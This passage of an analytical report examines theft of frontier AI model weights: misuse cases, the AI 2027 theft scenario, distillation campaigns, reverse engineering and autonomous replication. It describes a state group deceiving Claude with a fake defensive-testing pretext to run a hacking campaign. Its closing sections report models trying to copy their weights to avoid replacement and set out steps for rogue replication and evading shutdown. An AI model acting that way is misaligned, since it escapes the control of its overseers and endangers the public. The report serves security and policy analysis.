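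Because the filters were off, the participants had a good part of what a thief would have. But their models were mostly from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back at cloning. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. For untrained people using models of that generation, it is good evidence against a large effect. The results probably overstate how far they would get, because the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

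### Two cases without stolen weights

People have already misused frontier models through the developers' own servers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. A handful of outsiders gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Next Web reported that they belonged to a private Discord channel where people collect information about unreleased models, and that they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped them get in.

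The group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said the access came through a supplier's systems and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. This appears to be the incident described earlier, which Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning about it.

With the weights, the group could have kept using Mythos indefinitely, and Anthropic would have had no record of what they asked. But they would have had to pay for the chips and set up the servers themselves, which they avoided by getting access through the supplier. At the $48 an hour assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model, a weekend of use costs about $2,300. A few enthusiasts could occasionally afford that, though Mythos may well be larger than a trillion parameters and so cost more to run.

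In the second case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

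Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group broke into a handful of its targets. After noticing the activity in mid-September, the company spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. Claude's output had also hindered the hackers because it overstated findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

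If the group had held the weights, it could have removed the refusals and dropped the cover story. Anthropic would have had no logs to examine and no accounts to ban, so the campaign would have continued until a target noticed something wrong, and the other targets might never have been warned. Claude's fabrications would still have hindered the group just as much.

The case also shows why a state may not bother to steal weights for this purpose. Opening accounts under false pretences is far easier, and it was enough to get into several organisations. Stealing the weights would offer secrecy, freedom from account bans and access to models that the developer does not sell to the public. Those advantages matter most to an intelligence service that plans to keep hacking for years and already has the chips to run the models.

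### Skill, materials and targets

Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in discussing LLaMA, that writing the text was never the hard part of a scam. In a wider version of this argument, attackers run short of skill, materials and suitable targets long before they run short of advice, so better advice changes little.

In biology the argument is fairly strong. Most of the novices failed in a laboratory that someone else had stocked, and a real attacker would have to build and supply one without attracting attention. Models may be starting to help with this part too, since the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra did well on a computer test of evading DNA screening. But an attacker would still have to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work. The few people who already have training and a laboratory are probably the best placed to use a stolen model for a biological weapon.

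The argument is much weaker in cybersecurity. An attacker needs no rare materials, poorly defended targets are plentiful, and the model supplies the skill. In the 2025 campaign, people chose the targets and made the main decisions, while Claude did most of the work that would otherwise have needed a team of hackers.

Attackers using free models can make up some of the difference by retrying. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds seven times in ten, the attacker would need two attempts. When failure has no consequences, as when someone searches a copy of a program for flaws, the attacker with the free model only needs more computer time. On a live network, each failure may alert the defenders,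 so the stolen model has a real advantage there.

The criminals with the most to gain from stolen weights are gangs that break into companies and demand ransoms. They can turn access to a network into money, and the larger gangs could pay for the servers needed to run the model. Fraudsters have much less use for a frontier model, because a free one already writes convincing letters in any language.

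*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI's help as a credible concern, and looks for the causes in mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. A small terrorist cell is unlikely to break into Anthropic or OpenAI, and it would struggle to run a model as large as theirs even if someone gave it the weights. It would more likely use a free model with the refusals removed, or buy access to a stolen one from a criminal group that had the servers to run it.

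## Theft by a rival state: the AI 2027 scenario

Criminals would want a stolen model for what it can do immediately. A government with its own AI industry could also use it for AI research and so get better models sooner. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft, and the most detailed account is a fictional one in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI systems overtake the best human experts during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors based the story on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called it their best guess but warned that the part after 2026 was much less grounded. The theft takes place in February 2027, so it is still a prediction.

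### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company in the scenario, concentrates on models that speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain's methods improve as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it. Its model Agent-1 starts at 1.5 in early 2026, and a later version reaches 2. Agent-2 reaches 3 in January 2027.

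In AI 2027, China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older chips. The government starts merging its AI companies' research into one project and plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. It may get only one attempt, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. If China steals the current model, Agent-1, right away, it gives up the chance to steal a better one later, but if it waits, OpenBrain's defences may become too strong.

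The Chinese leaders wait. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, partly because the model seems able to copy itself and survive outside the company, but spies tell Beijing what Agent-2 can do. China steals the model in February 2027. Russia also tries, but fails. Russian spies regularly take research secrets from American companies, but these are of little use to a country without a major AI project.

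An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company alerts the White House. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because the Chinese have isolated their main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, where a single company makes most American AI chips.

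The quick detection is one of the story's more doubtful assumptions. Even *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors, allows the US government up to a month to find out. Real intrusions have gone unnoticed for much longer. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which reached several US government departments, had about 14 months before anyone caught them, according to Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). If OpenBrain had missed the theft for that long, it would have had less reason to tighten its security, and China could have come back for the next model.

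### DeepCent at half the pace

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power when it gets Agent-2. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, its chips are also weaker on average and of mixed types. As a result, it needs more chips, connecting them is harder, and its training code is slower and fails more often. Agent-2 is good at fixing these problems. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs, but it still has far fewer.

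By August 2027, DeepCent is running the stolen model and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but it progresses at only half the speed, mainly because it has too few chips. OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3 and has a multiplier of 25, compared with DeepCent's 10. Some Chinese leaders want another theft and others want to move against Taiwan, while the White House asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres.

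These numbers are roughly consistent. Suppose the theft brought DeepCent level with OpenBrain in February. A company working at half its rival's pace falls another half a month behind every month, so DeepCent would be three months behind by August and back to six months behind after a year. The gap in the story is slightly smaller, at two months, perhaps because a Chinese spy keeps passing OpenBrain's research secrets to Beijing until August.

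### What has changed since 2025

The AI 2027 forecasters have checked their predictions against events several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated that real progress was running at 58 to 66% of the story's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90%. At that pace, counting from the story's publication, a model like Agent-2 would arrive between about March and October 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, notes that three of the AI 2027 forecasters shifted their longer-range forecasts towards its view during 2025 and that two of them reversed course in early 2026.

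The scenario's predictions about China have been the least accurate. The August update reports no sign that the Chinese government is merging the country's AI companies or making it a priority to get chips for them. The update still gives 12% as a reasonable figure for China's share of computing power, but in the scenario the merged project controls almost half of that share even before the theft. A single Chinese company that received stolen weights today would have much less hardware to use them on than the merged project, so it would gain less unless the government stepped in.

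American security is also weaker than the authors expected. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026, but in their update the authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating, because neither is secure against its own AI agents, though they say the weights in particular may be better protected.

*AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over other American companies. No company has a lead like that in 2026, and a newer story from the same group, the AI Futures Project, puts OpenBrain only about a month ahead of its competitors. China steals Agent-2 in that story too (*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*). But when several companies are so close together, a real thief could steal from the one with the worst security and still get a model nearly as good as the leader's.

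Chinese developers can also copy American models more cheaply by distilling them. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of systematically distilling American frontier models. But outsiders can't distill models that developers keep to themselves, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, so a state has most reason to steal these models.

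### Why a state would keep the model secret

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives for a theft. The list is short and, Banerjee says, hastily written, but its reasoning about money is convincing. A state such as Russia could not profit by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. It could try selling access to a model that OpenAI had not released, but OpenAI would then probably release the model and undercut it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts even this, because free models are only a few months behind.

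A state that stole the weights probably wouldn't publish them, though activists might on principle. Publication would give the model to the state's own rivals, and the developer could prove where the model came from. For example, the developer might have trained the model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, and could then try the passphrase on the published copy.

The remaining uses are ones a state can keep secret. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development, but hacking may come first. In *AI 2027*, American officials care most about Agent-2's skill at cyberwarfare, since thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, expects in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI will master hacking before bioweapons, so hacking will be the first threat that forces governments to act. Secrecy is especially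 useful for hacking because a developer that knows which model a thief has can run the same model on its own country's software and fix the flaws it finds.

A state may be able to do some of the military work without stealing weights. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes an allegation that China already uses distilled American models for military purposes.

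Banerjee thinks a model is most worth stealing if it is unreleased and speeds up AI research. In the post's example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast, and a country that stole it could use it to overtake the leaders. Banerjee is less sure that other unreleased models are worth stealing, especially if the theft prompts developers to improve their security and the thief gets only one chance.

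Exposure would also harm the thief's diplomatic relations, though it is hard to say how much. The dispute over distillation gives some idea of the minimum. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. That dispute is about companies sending questions to a commercial service, and a government that stole the weights of an unreleased model could expect a harsher response. The prospect might not stop the theft. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if an American project promised unprecedented power over rival states, they would consider nearly any effort to steal from it justified. A state that thinks this way would accept the risk of exposure but would still have good reason to hide the theft.

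### How much research time a theft buys

The multiplier from *AI 2027* gives a simple estimate of what a stolen model adds to a country's research. If the model makes research m times as fast and the thief uses it for T months, the thief does m × T months' worth of research. T months' worth would have happened anyway, so the gain is (m − 1) × T months. A model with a multiplier of 1.5, used for six months, produces nine months' worth of research, a gain of three months. Banerjee's fivefold model would add 24 months in the same time.

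The formula assumes that the thief isn't already using AI to speed up its research. If the thief's own models make its research 1.5 times as fast and the stolen model makes it three times as fast, using the stolen model for six months gains the thief nine months of progress, rather than the twelve the basic formula gives. The benefit also lasts only as long as the stolen model's lead over open-weight models. With the three-month lead that Raschka measured, a multiplier of 1.5 would gain a month and a half.

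A shortage of chips reduces the gain further. AI research consists partly of planning and writing code, which a stolen model can speed up, and partly of running experiments, which take as long as the chips need. Say the model does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The overall multiplier is then

m = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If only half the work goes 1.5 times as fast, a month's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.83 months. The overall multiplier is then 1.2, so the gain over six months falls from three months to 1.2. The table gives this gain for other values.

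| Share of the work sped up | That share goes 1.5 times as fast | 5 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 24 months | No limit |
| 50% | 1.2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 26% | 0.6 months | 1.6 months | 2.1 months |

The bottom row uses Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures share of work rather than speed, and Claude presumably helps with much of the other 74% too, so the row probably understates the benefit. Anthropic addressed speed more directly in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed. By that account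 the multiplier was between 1 and 2, and six months with the stolen model would gain less than six months.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone vary widely. In surveys cited in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of 1.25 times, and seven months later they estimated 4 times. The update suggests that employees overestimate the speed-up, and Kokotajlo's own estimate is 2 times. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

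Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% six months later. If the trend continues, a model stolen in late 2027 could be worth far more than one stolen in 2026.

But a thief would probably get a smaller multiplier than the victim. In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. A rival with half the hardware would need 12% and 50% to do the same, leaving 38% for training and everything else, compared with OpenBrain's 69%. The rival could probably run the copies, but it would have to cut back on experiments or training.

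The multiplier also covers only improvements in methods. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of AI progress to better methods and the other half to more computing power, which stealing weights does not provide. A multiplier of 1.5 would therefore make overall progress only 1.25 times as fast, adding a month and a half of progress over six months.

### Weights or chips

Nevo made a strong case in 2024 that theft could close the gap between countries. Whoever has the weights avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs and can run the model cheaply. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that a stolen model might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would have been without it. Freely downloadable models have since weakened this argument, because stealing a released model would now put a country only about three months ahead of what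 it could download. Only stealing an unreleased model could give it a much larger lead.

In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls chips "the most important ingredient" for developing AI. It credits export controls with holding China back and says that Chinese laboratories have come close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants the controls enforced, so it is not neutral. But if talent and copying through distillation can keep companies with far fewer chips within a few months of the leaders, the gap does not depend on chips alone.

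The two positions are easier to reconcile when a country's level of AI capability is separated from its pace of progress. Stolen weights raise the thief's level once, by at most the victim's lead. Chips affect how fast the thief progresses afterwards, so at half OpenBrain's speed, DeepCent would fall six months behind again within a year. Distillation has been a more lasting way to keep up because companies can repeat it with each new release. A state that could steal every new model would have the same advantage, but a victim that detects the first theft will try to prevent the next.

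Chips would become even more important if AI did all the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems handle all of their own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. A country would need such a model to compete at all, so the first theft would be extremely valuable. But if two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips would pull ahead.

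However, much of the concern about theft has little to do with who leads in research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (January 2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty people from government, industry and research. Several participants called the theft of weights a strategic and geopolitical risk as well as a problem for the company that loses them. Many argued that a stolen model could add to a country's dangerous capabilities even if that country's own models were nearly as good. Some worried more about governments and groups that could never train a frontier model but could turn a stolen one into a weapon. A background paper for the meeting also warned that wider access might push countries to deploy AI hastily, without enough safety testing.

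The report does not name the speakers or give their evidence, but later tests support the point about near-equals. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the leading American models on general measures, yet it fell far short of them in the British and American institutes' hacking tests. A state also needs far fewer chips for this kind of use than DeepCent has in *AI 2027*, where its main site has the equivalent of two million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024. An intelligence service could run a trillion-parameter model on sixteen chips of a slightly newer type, and a few hundred would be enough for a sizeable hacking campaign.

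## Reverse engineering: what can be learned from stolen weights

A thief can also study stolen weights to learn how to build better models. AI companies that have fallen behind, and the governments that back them, are the most likely to try this because they have the researchers and chips. Nobody has publicly documented such a case with a stolen frontier model. The closest parallel is distillation by Chinese companies, which have trained models on the answers of American ones. This gives some idea of how much a rival can learn without the weights.

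### What the file reveals

A model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and tables, is the easiest thing to recover. A thief can find the number of layers by counting the repeated groups of tables. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has one row per token and one column per number in the list, so its shape gives the size of the vocabulary and the width of the model. Many large models have layers made up of separate blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A thief can also count the experts in each of these layers.

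A few settings can't be inferred from the shapes of the weight tables. One is the number of attention heads in each layer. These heads let a token draw on earlier tokens in different ways, and a table of 8,192 by 8,192 could serve either 64 heads of width 128 or 128 heads of width 64. A small configuration file usually accompanies the weights and lists such settings. Without it, a thief can try each plausible value and keep the one that gives sensible predictions.

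The weights also hold some of the training text, especially passages that appeared many times, but not most of it. A large model might be trained on twenty trillion tokens, which is about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token, far more than the one terabyte that a trillion-parameter model takes up. A thief can prompt the model to continue a passage, or calculate the exact probability it gives to a document. An unusually high probability suggests that the document was in the training data. This test works only for documents the thief already has or can guess.

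One exception, according to Banerjee, is a model that the developer trained on internal documents or kept training while it was in use. Its weights might contain some of the company's secrets, which a thief could extract with the right prompts. A reader of the post doubted that developers put their methods in the training data. Developers do have some reason to, since a model that does AI research would be more useful if it knew the company's techniques. But they can get much the same benefit by letting the model read the documents while it works, which leaves nothing in the weights.

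For a company that wants a better model soon, the weights are probably most valuable as a starting point for further training, as LLaMA's were for Alpaca and Vicuna. A thief who does this skips the long first stage of training and much of the research behind it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. However, the retrained model keeps the original's architecture and size, so the thief hasn't learned how to train a new model from scratch.

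Weights also help an attacker find weaknesses in the original model, which the developer may still be selling.

### What stays hidden

Training leaves its results in the weights but almost no record of the steps. Even the amount of training is uncertain. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic involved is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A thief can work out N from the files. For a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, C is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the developer used 10 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁵ if it used 40 trillion. The thief has to estimate D from how well the model performs.

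The thief also lacks the training data and the rules for choosing, cleaning and ordering it. The rest of the training recipe is missing too, including how quickly to adjust the weights at each stage, which tasks to set in reinforcement learning and how to grade the answers.

The most serious gap in stolen weights may be the lack of any record of failed experiments. A thief can see from the file that 256 experts per layer worked, but not whether the developer also tried 64 and 512, or whether a rejected design would suit the thief's chips better. The file also lacks the software that keeps tens of thousands of chips training together and recovers when some fail.

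### The distillation campaigns

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small academic example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

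American companies complain about much larger campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the company does not sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
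| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, perhaps few enough to pass as a busy customer. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

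Anthropic later gave higher figures, linking Alibaba to 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. Its threat report that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

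In September, the US government made its own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

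The advisory is weaker on details. It lists the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. At least some of the dates or pairings must be wrong.

There is better evidence that distillation happens. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, so Anthropic is not the only company making the accusation. Chinese researchers have also described the practice in their own publications. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

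China's main defence is that distillation is common practice. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide. The ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and accuses Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory offers no evidence. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

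The ministry is right that distillation is widespread and legitimate, and Anthropic agrees. But that does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weak where those companies distilled open-weight models whose licences allow it.

### How much distillation helps

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

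The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of which stages of training distillation could plausibly replace, though it cannot settle the question. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would total about 58 billion tokens, or 0.3% of a 20-trillion-token training set. That is far too little for the first stage of training, in which a model picks up language and general knowledge, but a great deal for the later stages, in which it learns to reason, write code and use tools.

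IAPS cautions that another model's answers do not always improve the student, because they can interact unpredictably with its earlier training, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's account partly addresses the doubt about reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs, and that distillers also use its models to generate practice tasks.

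### What weights would add to the answers

A commercial service returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few alternative tokens. Someone who runs the model gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the student's. A distiller who has only the text trains the student to reduce

−log q(x)

where x is the one token that the teacher's software picked. With the weights, the distiller can reduce

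−Σ p(v) log q(v)

summed over the whole vocabulary. If the distiller samples the teacher enough times, the first quantity averages out to the second, so the weights provide the same lesson with much less noise. Suppose the teacher gives some token a probability of 1%. With text alone, the distiller would need about 100 samples of the same step to see that token once on average. With the weights, one run gives the figure directly.

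Training a student model on the stolen model's token probabilities is easiest when both models split text into the same tokens, but rival companies' models usually don't. The thief would then have to convert the probabilities approximately or adapt the student to the stolen model's vocabulary.

Access to the model's reasoning could be worth more. Developers often hide or summarise the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. With the weights, either company could have run the model and read its original reasoning.

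A thief could also distil abilities that the developer's filters block. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, yet K3 did far worse than the leading closed models in the British and American hacking tests, possibly because Fable 5's filters kept most of its hacking skill out of that data. Fable 5 has the same weights as the less restricted Mythos 5, so a thief who had them could have generated the training data without the filters.

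Finally, a thief can generate as much data as the hardware allows without losing accounts. If the pair of servers described earlier, at $48 an hour, produced 5,000 tokens a second, generating 58 billion tokens would take 133 days and cost about $154,000. Ten pairs would take 13 days for the same total price, which is a small expense for a company that can train large models.

### RAND on algorithmic insights

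Distillation transfers a model's capabilities, while algorithmic insights are the know-how for making models. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) divides these insights into three groups. The last column of the table below gives an estimate of what the weights would reveal about each.

| Insights about | Examples | What the weights show |
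|---|---|---|
| Preparing and running the main training | Architecture, data cleaning, training algorithms | Most of the architecture |
| Training the model further | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The improved model, but not the method |
| Running the finished model | Rounding weights, software around the model | The rounding, if the thief took a rounded copy |

RAND gives a rough estimate of how much compute better methods save. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Methods that are t months ahead therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2^(t/8), which is a factor of eight for methods two years ahead. A company with half its rival's chips could make up the difference with methods eight months ahead.

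Few thieves could gain anything close to a two-year advantage in methods. At the same rate, a three-month advantage is worth a factor of only 1.3. The pace may also have changed since 2023. If each halving took twelve months, a two-year advantage would be worth a factor of four.

Weights alone would provide only part of this. If the architecture accounts for a quarter of the progress, measured in halvings, a thief who learned just the architecture of a model two years ahead would gain a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, instead of eight. With a three-month lead, the gain would be about 7%. The quarter is an assumption, and a single unusual design could be worth much more.

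Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model, because a developer can apply them to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. A thief who stole the technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards, though they would not have gained a model to run and would still have needed compute, data and engineers.

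Insights can also be much smaller than weights. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a casual conversation. A spy who wants to know how to build the next model might therefore do better to cultivate a researcher as a source than to copy a terabyte of weights.

### Would the weights help to build the next model?

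Banerjee thinks that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". The behaviour of companies that release open-weight models supports this. Mozilla found that they usually withhold their data recipes, so they apparently expect to keep much of their advantage after anyone can inspect the model. This would be a poor strategy if rivals could work out the recipes from the weights.

But those companies often describe their architectures in technical reports, so their weights reveal little that is new. A closed frontier model might contain a design that nobody outside the company has seen. The RAND report notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and some very large advances, including the transformer, have come from architecture.

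A thief who found an unfamiliar design would still have to train models with and without it to learn whether it made the model better or was chosen only to suit the developer's hardware. These experiments need chips, though far fewer than the developer used to find the design among many failures. The thief would also already know that the design works in a full-size model.

The more practical argument for the value of weights is that a company can use a stolen model to train another model without understanding how the stolen one works. The stolen model can generate training examples, write practice problems and grade the student model's answers. But the student mostly learns what its teacher can already do. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

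Banerjee also says that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's other secrets. If so, a thief would rarely have to work from the weights alone. The thief could use training code and experiment logs from the same network to learn the reasons for choices that the weights file only records, and could use the stolen model to check that these documents described it correctly.

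The evidence so far suggests that Banerjee is mostly right about the weights alone. They could bring a capable developer close to the victim's level, but they contain little information about how to go beyond it.

### How soon the thief benefits

A company benefits much sooner from running the stolen model than from studying it. The times below are rough estimates for one that already has the chips and staff it needs.

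| Use of the weights | First benefit | How long the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Days to weeks | Until free models match it, about three months for a released model |
| Train it further | Weeks | Somewhat longer, if the training adds new abilities |
| Distil it into the company's own model | One to several months | Until the company would have reached that level anyway |
| Copy its architecture | The next full training run, often several months away | Possibly several generations, unless others publish or discover the design |

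If the stolen model has already been released, a slow project to distil it could finish after an equally capable model had become free to download. The thief would then have saved little except the trouble of distilling through fraudulent accounts. Unreleased weights are worth much more to a rival developer, because it has more time before an equally capable model is free to download and there is no public service to distil from. The rival could also run the model to speed up its own research while its engineers studied the weights.

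The knowledge engineers gain from stolen weights is harder to take away than a running model. A cloud company can shut down the servers on which a thief runs the weights, but that doesn't affect a new model the thief has already trained with the same design.

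## Autonomous operation: replication tests and the July 2026 agent incident

Autonomous operation is the only one of the four pathways in which no person decides what happens to a stolen model. The model keeps itself running, finds its own chips and may make further copies. No frontier model appears to have done this outside a test. The best evidence on this pathway comes from experiments in which models copied weights between servers, and from a July 2026 break-in by hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

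### Three routes to an unsupervised model

A thief might deliberately release a stolen model as a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Criminals already release worms, and a stolen model could spread the same way while adapting its attack to each new network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) discusses both AI worms of this kind and agents that spread on their own initiative.

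A thief might also lose control of the model by accident. A gang or spy agency that runs hundreds of hacking agents probably monitors them less closely than a developer would, and an agent could copy the weights to a machine the thief doesn't know about. The thief would then have trouble getting help, because warning the developer or a hosting company would mean admitting the theft.

Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies out its own weights, is the only pathway that needs no human thief. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a disloyal employee, since both have authorised access to an organisation's systems and can do damage, intentionally or not. The memo is mainly about models that governments use, but the comparison also suits AI companies, whose models increasingly work on the same networks as their researchers.

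Some models have tried to copy themselves in tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep operating. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in a contrived test will not necessarily do so in ordinary use.

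### What the model would have to do

METR called this threat "rogue replication" in 2024, meaning agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a frontier model, that would involve several steps:

- **Getting the weights.** A human thief has already done this. A model that acts alone has to reach its own weights and send out perhaps a terabyte of data unnoticed.
- **Getting compute.** The model can rent chips or take over someone else's.
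- **Earning money.** A model that rents has to pay the bill every month.
- **Copying itself.** It has to move the weights and the software around them to a new machine, and start them there.
- **Avoiding shutdown.** Hosting companies, the owners of hijacked machines and the police will all try to stop it once they know about it.

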